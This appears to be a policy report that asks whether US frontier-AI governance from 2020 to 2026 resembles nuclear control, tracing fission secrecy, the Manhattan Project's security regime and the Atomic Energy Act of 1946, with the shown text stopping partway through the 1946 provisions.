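# What US policy on frontier AI would have looked like on the nuclear model, and how policy from 2020 to 2026 compares

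## Why nuclear policy is used as a yardstick for AI policy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies train. In recent years American officials, researchers and company heads have compared it with the atomic bomb, and many of them have asked for similar government control. The United States has a detailed record of what nuclear control involved. After 1945 Congress made nuclear knowledge secret by law, and the government took ownership of the material needed for bombs, funded the laboratories and vetted the people who worked in them.

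If Washington had treated frontier AI between 2020 and 2026 as it once treated nuclear technology, a law would have made key technical knowledge secret, whoever discovered it. The government would have owned the scarcest input and the laboratories, which companies or universities would have run under contract. Every researcher with access would have undergone a background investigation. Some of these controls would have come early and some late, and Congress would have relaxed parts of them after a few years, because the nuclear controls changed a good deal between 1939 and 1979.

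### What a bomb needs and what a model needs

In a fission bomb, a neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 can split it into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and one or more neutrons that can split other nuclei. Under the right conditions, this chain reaction sustains itself. In August 1945, the Hiroshima bomb created those conditions by quickly bringing together two pieces of enriched uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb did so by compressing a sphere of plutonium (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*, 2009).

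Getting the material for a nuclear bomb is much harder than understanding how the bomb works. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is typically 90 per cent or more. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which has such similar chemical and physical properties that separating the two (enrichment) is difficult and expensive. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then extract it from the highly radioactive fuel with remote-handling equipment behind heavy shielding. A bomb needs only a small amount of either material. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) cites figures of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material. But only a state has the means to build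 the plants that produce these materials.

The budget of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, was divided in a similar way. The project had cost about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, before adjusting for inflation, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, took $1.19 billion of that, and Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium, took $390 million. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons, cost $74 million, or about 4 per cent of the total.

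Outsiders were able to work out how to design a nuclear weapon. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked a handful of young physicists to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. Within three years they had a design for a "credible nuclear weapon", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025). The exercise did not cover how they would have obtained the plutonium. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that even before the first test in July 1945, the Manhattan Project's own scientists knew there was no single "secret" they could keep to stop the bomb from spreading. US law went on to control the knowledge as well as the material.

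A frontier model requires more ingredients than a nuclear weapon. Developers need compute (computing power, which engineers count in operations), data, methods, and people who know how to combine them. They use these to produce the model weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, the model makes predictions about enormous quantities of data, and an algorithm measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly. This cycle repeats on thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model.

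Governments can restrict computing power much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, which is why writers on AI so often treat chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Large training runs need big data centres that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them. Computing power is easy to measure, and a small number of firms dominate several steps of the chip supply chain.

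The nuclear comparison fits AI only loosely. Inspectors know from physics, mostly in advance, how much plutonium is dangerous. Panda points out that nobody can derive a comparable figure for compute, since data quality, training methods and system design also matter a great deal. The problem is growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power when it answers, although larger initial runs still help. A rule that counts only the operations in the initial run would therefore miss part of what makes a model capable. Each bomb also needs its own few kilograms of metal, whereas a developer pays for a training run once, and models spread cheaply after someone releases the weights, according to *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*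 (2025).

### How the United States ordinarily keeps secrets

Most official secrets in the United States exist because an official decided that they should. The rules come largely from a succession of presidential orders, the first of which Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940, as Kosar recounts in *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (2009), a report for Congress. Barack Obama's version, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), allows classification only under four conditions, all of which must hold:

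- an official with the authority to classify makes the decision;
- the government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it;
- the information falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources, or scientific and technological matters that bear on national security;
- the official concludes that one could reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

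Several provisions favour openness. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and one in doubt about the level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) must choose the lower. If the official cannot name an earlier date, classification expires after ten years by default. This can be extended to 25 years for sensitive subjects, and longer for the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security cannot be classified.

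For AI, the condition about ownership and control matters most. If a company trains a model with its own money for its own customers, the government does not own the model. On a plain reading of the order, officials could not classify its weights as Secret, however dangerous they thought the weights were. Work under a federal contract would be different. Under the order, contractors, licensees and grantees who produce information they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

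The order leaves nuclear information to the Atomic Energy Act. Under that act, a category called Restricted Data is secret from the start, without any official decision, and stays secret unless the government releases it.

### The nuclear comparison in AI governance research

Analysts have compared AI with dozens of things, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks the nuclear comparison has prevailed and calls it "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

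*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the best guide to scholarly work on the analogy. Sophia Hatz, of Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined to include Cold War arms races. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only argued for extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI. This left 43 works.

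That figure measures the size of a specialised literature, not the share of all writing on AI governance that uses the comparison. Hatz's impression is that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophe and international security, while the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles grew out of product safety law and ideas of responsible innovation.

She sorts the 43 works by the problem they address. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, and their findings on secrecy are discouraging. Katja Grace (2015) finds that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success in persuading colleagues to withhold fission research. Toby Ord (2022) stresses that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that AI developers should not delay safety work in the hope of keeping a lead secret. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) argue that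 secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. They also find that, for a few years after 1944, people seriously considered ideas that would normally look naive, including the Baruch Plan, the American proposal to the United Nations for international control of atomic energy.

Most writers on international strategy reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but they borrow other Cold War ideas. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening the infrastructure it would depend on. Many others discuss whether AI needs its own IAEA. Most stress how badly the model would transfer, because software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, though Mauricio Baker (2023) thinks verification could be manageable if inspectors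 concentrated on chips.

The remaining works, which are the most optimistic, concern domestic safety regulation. They draw on the regulated nuclear power industry of later decades for the idea that developers should have to show that their risks fall below a set threshold, and for schemes for liability and incident reporting. A 2017 Harvard study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, which assessed how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, comes closer to examining the system of secrecy and state ownership that Congress set up after the Second World War.

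Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for strategic competition and warnings about approaches that failed. It also makes it possible to discuss ambitious proposals, because statesmen once took similar ones seriously. Her selection rules favour this result somewhat, since authors who saw nothing to learn from nuclear history were less likely to write papers drawing lessons from it. She acknowledges that the method is limited because there is only one nuclear history, and nobody can rerun it with a different policy.

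### Three claims that often travel together

Writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons may be claiming that AI resembles nuclear technology, that governments should control it in the same way, or that the United States has done so. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* compares AI to nuclear technology because both carry a risk of irreversible and catastrophic failure, not because their physics is alike. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) cites a letter in which leading machine-learning scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also cites Elon Musk's view that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

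The comparison with nuclear technology does not settle what governments should do, and people have used it to support different policies. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed international oversight by an equivalent of the IAEA. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a domestic regulator modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants. The commission that called for a new Manhattan Project wanted the government to race, with a crash programme of its own. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes an exchange in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, held up the IAEA as a guide even though he did not explicitly endorse the nuclear comparison.

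This report examines only whether the US government has governed AI as it governed nuclear technology, which is a question of fact. Whether the analogy is sound and whether the policy was wise are separate questions. A reader could reject the analogy and still find that officials copied the nuclear rules closely, or believe AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and find that officials did almost nothing.

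Taken as a whole, the US approach to frontier AI clearly differs from its approach to nuclear technology. Participants in a February 2026 roundtable convened by the Federation of American Scientists complained that Washington habitually invokes the Manhattan Project, even though private companies build and pay for frontier AI and the government cannot rely on centralised secrecy or direct control. Comparing individual controls is more informative, because nuclear control consisted of separate measures and a government can adopt one without the others. It might, for example, restrict exports severely while leaving research entirely open.

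### What a benchmark has to fix

The choice of year can bias a comparison between nuclear and AI policy, even unintentionally. Hatz observes that the nuclear analogy "is not monolithic". Early papers in her sample tended to focus on the 1940s, while more recent ones often focus on the later period of inspections and treaties. A requirement that companies submit new models for government review before release would look severe compared with the physicists' voluntary silence of 1940, mild compared with the secret state programme of 1943, and fairly similar to the private reactor licences that followed the law of 1954. Each comparison therefore needs a date for both the nuclear control and the AI measure.

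The comparison also requires matching years in nuclear history to years in AI history. After the bombing of Hiroshima and the American statement that followed, the whole world knew that atomic weapons had arrived. Panda doubts that the arrival of transformative AI will be nearly as easy to recognise. Any such matching is therefore a choice, and it can determine whether Washington appears to have moved early or late.

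The evidence should also be limited to actions that change someone's legal position and leave a record readers can check, such as statutes, orders, contracts, licence refusals and mandatory background checks. Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" doesn't qualify because it was a phrase in a speech or an interview and changed nobody's legal position.

The scoring rules have to come before the results, because a scorer who already knows the outcome could decide that voluntary testing counts for a lot or export controls for a little. There is only one nuclear history and one AI history, so no larger sample would expose that bias. Later sections use eight indicators and a scale from 0 to 4, which were created for this report and have no official standing. Readers who would weight the controls differently can substitute their own numbers, because the acts and dates stay the same.

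## 1939 to 1945: from voluntary silence to a secret state programme

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons split its nuclei into two roughly equal pieces. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939, and ten days later he and Enrico Fermi described it at a conference in Washington. The US government did not yet have a policy on the subject. Physicists imposed the first controls, followed by federal research administrators and, from 1942, the Army.

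### The physicists try to keep fission quiet

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York with no job or home, made the first attempt. He had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and while living in Britain he patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for money. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs what happened next from letters, cables and interviews.

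After the discovery of fission, the prospect of a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research in Paris, warning that bombs might be possible and promising to cable if the physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled asking for silence only if experiments showed that fission did emit neutrons. Fermi, by then at Columbia University, had already answered the idea with "Nuts!" Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot himself and did not mention secrecy. No cable followed for weeks, and in March the French team reported in *Nature* that fission released neutrons.

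The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed to delay publication. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers.

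On 31 March their colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled the French to propose that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals not print them until the authors were sure publication would do no harm. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Bohr went along although he doubted the secret could be kept.

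No one had the authority to enforce the scheme, so a single refusal was enough to end it. Joliot cabled in the first week of April that his opinion was "to publish now". *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 history, attributes the failure to a single letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart gives more reasons for the French refusal. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team feared that competitors would publish first, leaving it struggling to raise money for nuclear power. As far as the team knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan. A mistaken American press release had also led the team to think that the important facts were already leaking.

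Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries.

### A committee without powers, and a voluntary censor

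The American government was slow to take an interest. George Pegram of Columbia telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939, and the Navy asked only to be kept informed. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Szilard's help, warning Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany might be working on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, made the case to Roosevelt on 11 October. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a Department of Energy history, Roosevelt hesitated over the money but was persuaded at breakfast the next morning.

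Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met on 21 October. Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the other two members were an Army officer and a naval officer. The committee could recommend spending but could not give orders to scientists, universities or journals. It asked for four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide, and in February 1940 the Army and Navy supplied the first $6,000.

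Szilard wanted the committee to deal with secrecy as well. He suggested topping up the salaries of young physicists who withheld their work, since they would be giving up the publications their careers depended on. At a meeting on 27 April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, replied that the scientists could censor themselves as they thought necessary, but that the government would do nothing.

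Some physicists had already begun withholding results. Szilard had held back a paper on reactor design in February. Pegram persuaded an angry Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more nuclei. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, which the chemist Glenn Seaborg later named plutonium. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of that process without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

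That spring Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to make the practice general. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a small subcommittee on uranium and told the editors whether to print them. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "purely voluntary".

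Scientists agreed to withhold papers much more readily in June 1940 than in April 1939. French resistance to the German invasion was collapsing, and the British had stopped publishing when war broke out. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure. Katja Grace's doubts about Szilard's campaign fit 1939 better than 1940.

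Silence may have had a military effect. German scientists mismeasured carbon later in 1940, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is speculative, because the German programme had other troubles. Gosling notes that the German government never formed a coherent strategy for it.

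### Federal contracts bring federal secrecy

On 27 June 1940, with Roosevelt's approval, the government set up the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) under Vannevar Bush, the president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. The NDRC took over the Uranium Committee and removed its military members. Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership, which excluded Szilard, Fermi and Teller, who had pressed hardest for secrecy or done much of the early work.

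Private foundations paid for most American fission research until the NDRC signed its first uranium contract on 8 November 1940, giving Columbia $40,000 for a year of experiments. By November 1941 officials had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000 in total, a small sum by wartime standards. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

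Researchers who accepted the money also had to follow secrecy rules. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the committee's members had to convince sceptical officers that professors could keep secrets. They took an oath of allegiance and required one from their staff, and chief investigators signed secrecy pledges. Key employees needed security clearance from the Army or the Navy, whichever was sponsoring the work. From August 1940 the NDRC followed military classification procedures, using the stricter rule wherever the two services differed. A document's author classified it provisionally, and the committee's secretary made the final decision.

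The NDRC also adopted compartmentalisation, giving each person only the classified information he needed for his task. Scientists later blamed the Army for this, but Quist shows that civilian science administrators introduced it. A university could decline a contract, but once it had signed, its researchers worked under government secrecy. As more physicists took on war work, Breit's committee ran out of papers. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret.

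### The Army takes over

On 28 June 1941 Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development by executive order. Bush ran it and reported directly to the president, and the office took over the uranium work. The American scientific reviews that spring and summer were lukewarm about a bomb, but a British report that Bush saw in draft in July changed his prospects. It estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would produce an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in roughly two years.

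Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to move quickly on research but not to start production without further permission. He restricted discussion of policy to six people: himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush, and James Conant, the president of Harvard. Roosevelt approved Bush's next report on 19 January 1942, when the country was already at war.

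The Army became responsible for building the plants on 17 June 1942. Its Corps of Engineers knew how to build on a large scale, and Bush and his colleagues thought the Army best able to enforce secrecy. At first civilians still ran the university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million of the proposed 1943 budget, while the engineers had $54 million. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August and on 17 September put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. On 2 December Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Roosevelt approved full-scale production on 28 December.

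All these decisions rested on the authority of the president and the War Department. Congress had passed no law on atomic energy, and almost none of its members knew about the project.

### Compartments, clearances and censors

Groves extended compartmentalisation from the laboratories to almost everything the project did. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how managers divided up blueprints so that no one could see the overall design, and had equipment made in one place and assembled in another. They split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, which separated uranium isotopes with magnets, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making. A written agreement of June 1943 listed what information the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could share and who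 could share it. It barred them from exchanging information about production reactors, weapons and schedules.

Many scientists hated compartmentalization. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month. Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if compartments had not kept related findings apart. He was a committed opponent of the policy, and no one can test his figure, but Quist accepts that compartmentalization caused a significant delay in at least one case. The physicist James Franck thought the secrecy had probably been necessary, but still spoke of the "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

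Access depended on a background check, but Groves would overrule his own investigators when he needed someone badly. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer concluded that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July because he considered him "absolutely essential to the project". Junior staff had less protection. When investigators identified some at Berkeley who were passing information to Soviet contacts, the laboratory dismissed them, and where possible the Army drafted them and posted them where it could watch them.

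American editors and broadcasters, by contrast, were already following a voluntary wartime code when the Office of Censorship asked them on 28 June 1943 to say nothing about subjects including atomic energy, atom smashing, uranium, plutonium, heavy water and cyclotrons. Project staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for breaches. When a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state, officials had the item withdrawn before it spread widely. At Los Alamos, which was under military administration, censorship extended to the mail.

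Groves applied the need-to-know rule to Congress as well. The early money came from the Army's general engineering funds, so nobody had to explain it. That was no longer possible when the project needed at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year. On 18 February 1944 the secretary of war, Bush and the Army chief of staff briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June the same officials or their deputies briefed four senators. The leaders promised to get the appropriations through without revealing their purpose. Five members of the House Appropriations Committee inspected the Tennessee site in May 1945, after one congressman had refused to approve the money on trust.

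These measures worked against Germany and Japan, whose spies were never detected inside the project, but failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed the Soviets much of what he knew about the bomb, and American counterintelligence did not discover the spying at Los Alamos until after the war. Carelessness was a more frequent problem than espionage. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites the project's declassified official history for its count of more than 1,500 leak investigations. Most of the leaks that security staff traced came from negligence or ignorance.

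### Land, factories, ore and patents

The government acquired the land it needed and paid private firms to build and run the plants. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Army acquired 59,000 acres and removed the families who lived there. Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, built the electromagnetic plant, and Tennessee Eastman operated it. DuPont's managers were reluctant to take on the plutonium works and thought mass production by 1945 unlikely even under the best conditions, but they agreed after Groves appealed to their patriotism. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury.

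Nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work, so the project paid for several at once and skipped most of the pilot plants. According to Gosling, Groves had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, somewhat more than Brookings estimates. At its peak the project employed roughly 130,000 people. Gosling compares its plant, payroll and labour force with those of the American car industry.

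Uranium ore was a smaller problem than the machinery to process it. In June 1940 Sachs and members of the Uranium Committee discussed approaching Union Minière, the company that mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, and Sachs did so soon afterwards. By 1942 there were 1,200 tons of high-grade ore in storage on Staten Island, and the projected need up to mid-1944 was 150 tons. Officials still arranged further supplies from Canada and from the Colorado Plateau, the only American source. They bought the ore, and Congress did not claim ownership of fissionable material until four years later.

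Patents also mattered because an ordinary patent makes an invention public. Szilard had avoided this with a secret British patent. The US Commissioner of Patents, C. P. Coe, helped to run military research as a member of the NDRC from its creation. After the war, a committee advising Groves on what to release counted damage to the country's "patent position" as a reason to keep information secret.

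### What the government kept secret, and what it published

The Manhattan Project kept its information secret through administrative rules from the start, before any law created Restricted Data. An internal bulletin of November 1943 demanded great caution with "all information—written or oral—relative to this Project". Army rules classified even minor administrative and technical matters, and the lowest grade was called Restricted. The duty of secrecy came from employment, contracts, pledges and military regulations, so it applied to people inside the project. A physicist outside it who independently worked out the same facts faced only Breit's voluntary committee and whatever the general espionage laws covered. In 1946 Congress worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic secrets.

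The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 revealed the most important fact, that a fission bomb could work. Within a week the government published the Smyth Report, a general technical account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. According to Quist's *Declassifying Classified Information*, each item in the report had to be important for understanding the project or useful to scientists. Competent scientists also had to know it already or be able to work it out. Finally, either it had no real bearing on making bombs, or a team of fifteen in a well-equipped college laboratory could have discovered it within a year.

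Quist acknowledges that the report contained information that would help other countries build a bomb. The project's leaders judged that the benefits outweighed this risk. Citizens needed some knowledge of atomic energy to form a view on policy. The people who had worked on the project were about to face questions from the press, politicians and colleagues, and the report showed them what they could discuss, which made it easier to keep the rest secret.

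In November 1945 Groves appointed a committee under the physical chemist Richard Tolman to decide what else to release. Its members doubted that concealing scientific information could contribute to American security in the long term. They thought close control might make sense only if war was likely within five or ten years, and warned that even then it would leave the country disastrously weaker in perhaps twenty years. President Truman approved the first declassification guide, dated 30 March 1946. That spring, according to APS News (2024), Tolman wrote to the editor of the *Physical Review* that the Army wanted to make useful scientific information generally available, and the journal could begin to print papers it had held back during the war.

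### A state industry before there was a law

On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass a law on atomic energy. By then the government had spent some $2 billion, owned the production plants and had used two bombs. Congress had to decide who should run an industry that the Army had already built. There was no large private nuclear industry to nationalise, because the government had begun funding the work in 1940, when it still consisted of university experiments.

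The war made this order of events possible. Because of it, editors and scientists accepted censorship that many had rejected in 1939, the Army had a budget large enough to conceal the project's early costs, and congressional leaders supported spending they could not explain to their colleagues. The wartime arrangements outlasted the fighting by more than a year. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in summer 1946, and Groves's organisation remained in charge until a civilian commission replaced it on 1 January 1947.

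## 1946: what the Atomic Energy Act put under state control

When President Truman asked Congress for an atomic energy law in October 1945, the War Department already had a bill ready. Congress argued for ten months and passed a different one, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's bomb plants and bomb material. It also made a whole field of knowledge secret, including what private citizens worked out on their own.

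### The Army's bill and McMahon's

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, appointed a committee to recommend legislation. Its members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had been working on a draft since 1944. Quist reports that two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, turned the draft into the bill that Representative May and Senator Johnson introduced in early October. According to the Nuclear Museum, the May-Johnson bill would have given the government, and possibly the military, complete control over the further development of atomic energy, with limited room for non-profit research.

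Groves assumed that Congress would pass the bill, but scientists who had resented the Army's management lobbied effectively against it. Those at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition, objecting to the power the bill gave the military and to its strict security rules. The Chicago group enlisted a law professor, Edward Levi, who argued that the government should not endorse a bill that amounted to a ruling on how best to do research.

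The scientists also asked the public to help them win longer hearings. Most Americans had rarely seen scientists active in politics, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the public as generally on their side. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, Congress and eventually Truman rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power.

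Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, saw a chance to make atomic energy his issue. On 20 December 1945 he introduced a bill that proposed a civilian programme with much less secrecy. Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, says the bill looked like something the scientists would have written themselves.

### How the bill came to cover all nuclear information

McMahon's first draft would have let scientists freely share "basic scientific information", which included theoretical knowledge and all achievable results. The government would have restricted "related technical information", which covered the processes for achieving those results. A physicist could have published that a reaction was possible but not how to produce it.

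At a Senate hearing in January 1946, W. H. Davis testified that basic knowledge and practical know-how ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". The senators could not find a workable line between the two.

The next month Groves leaked to the press the news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed when he defected. Wellerstein writes that the ring didn't much worry Groves, who had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the story badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. It also reinforced Congress's worries about the Espionage Act.

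In April the Senate committee gave the armed forces a formal role in the commission's work and replaced McMahon's two kinds of information with a single secret category called Restricted Data. Wellerstein explains that the wording was the last of several awkward attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy without letting it decide what was secret. The drafters did this by making the information secret in the law itself.

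After the Senate passed the bill in June, the House of Representatives added a requirement that the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigate everyone with access to Restricted Data, and raised the maximum penalty for espionage to death or life imprisonment. The two chambers kept both changes when they negotiated the final bill.

Patents caused another dispute in those negotiations. Senator Millikin of Colorado spoke for 90 minutes in favour of the Senate's restrictive version, which prevailed. According to Byron Miller, who helped to write the law, Millikin had concluded that only the Senate's text would protect secrecy and serve the public interest in a field that taxpayers had paid to develop (quoted in Atomic Insights, *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition?*).

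### A civilian commission

Section 2 created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five full-time members appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so a policy disagreement was not grounds for removal. A general manager handled administration, and four divisions dealt with research, production, engineering and military applications. Only the director of the military division had to be a military officer. A committee of nine civilians gave scientific advice.

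The armed forces lost control of the programme but kept a say through a Military Liaison Committee. The commission had to consult it on anything the committee considered relevant to military use, including control of information about weapons. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the secretary of war or the secretary of the navy, and either could take the matter to the president, who had the final word.

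Section 15 set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". All bills mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, which could also compel witnesses to testify and hire its own experts. Only a few members of Congress had known about the bomb project during the war. The act gave eighteen members a legal right to information, though the rest still had to rely on that small group.

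The commission had unusual freedom in spending money. Congress could let it account for part of its budget simply by certifying the spending, and the commission could skip competitive bidding if it certified that national security required this.

Section 9 provided for the transfer of the Army's atomic program to the commission, including its plants, weapons, patents, contracts and technical records. Section 3 required the commission to do research in its own facilities and to pay universities, companies and other private bodies to do research. Research contracts could not restrict the spread of scientific information more than the law already did. This clause preserved McMahon's original approach, but its effect depended entirely on how much the law prohibited.

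### Plants, fissionable material and ore

Congress set its strictest rules for the production of bomb material, the stage that had cost the Manhattan Project the most. Section 4 made it illegal for any "person" to own a plant that produced fissionable material, or to produce the material without authority. The act defined "person" to include companies, universities, state governments and other federal agencies, so the ban applied to the Army as well as DuPont. The commission owned the plants, and the president decided at least once a year how much they should make.

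Private firms could still run the plants under contract, as they had during the war. They had to submit to frequent inspections, report on their work and follow the commission's security rules, and they needed permission to subcontract. Anyone who wanted to build, buy or sell a production plant, or important components designed specially for one, needed a licence.

The act let universities and others own research equipment that made fissionable material if, in the commission's opinion, it could not produce enough for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". Congress did not set a limit in grams, so the commission decided case by case.

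Section 5 gave the commission title to all existing and future fissionable material in the United States. The category covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material the commission determined to be capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. A laboratory could keep its sample with the commission's permission but no longer owned it. The state also owned any material that an exempt university machine produced.

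Owners had a right to "just compensation", which the commission calculated. An owner who thought the figure too low received half of it immediately and could sue the government for the rest. These rules cost little to apply in 1946 because the government had paid for nearly all the fissionable material in the country.

The commission could distribute material for research, medical therapy or licensed uses, with or without charge, but it kept ownership and could never give one applicant enough to build a bomb. Congress instructed it to distribute enough for widespread independent research. The commission had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used it for a purpose not described in their application.

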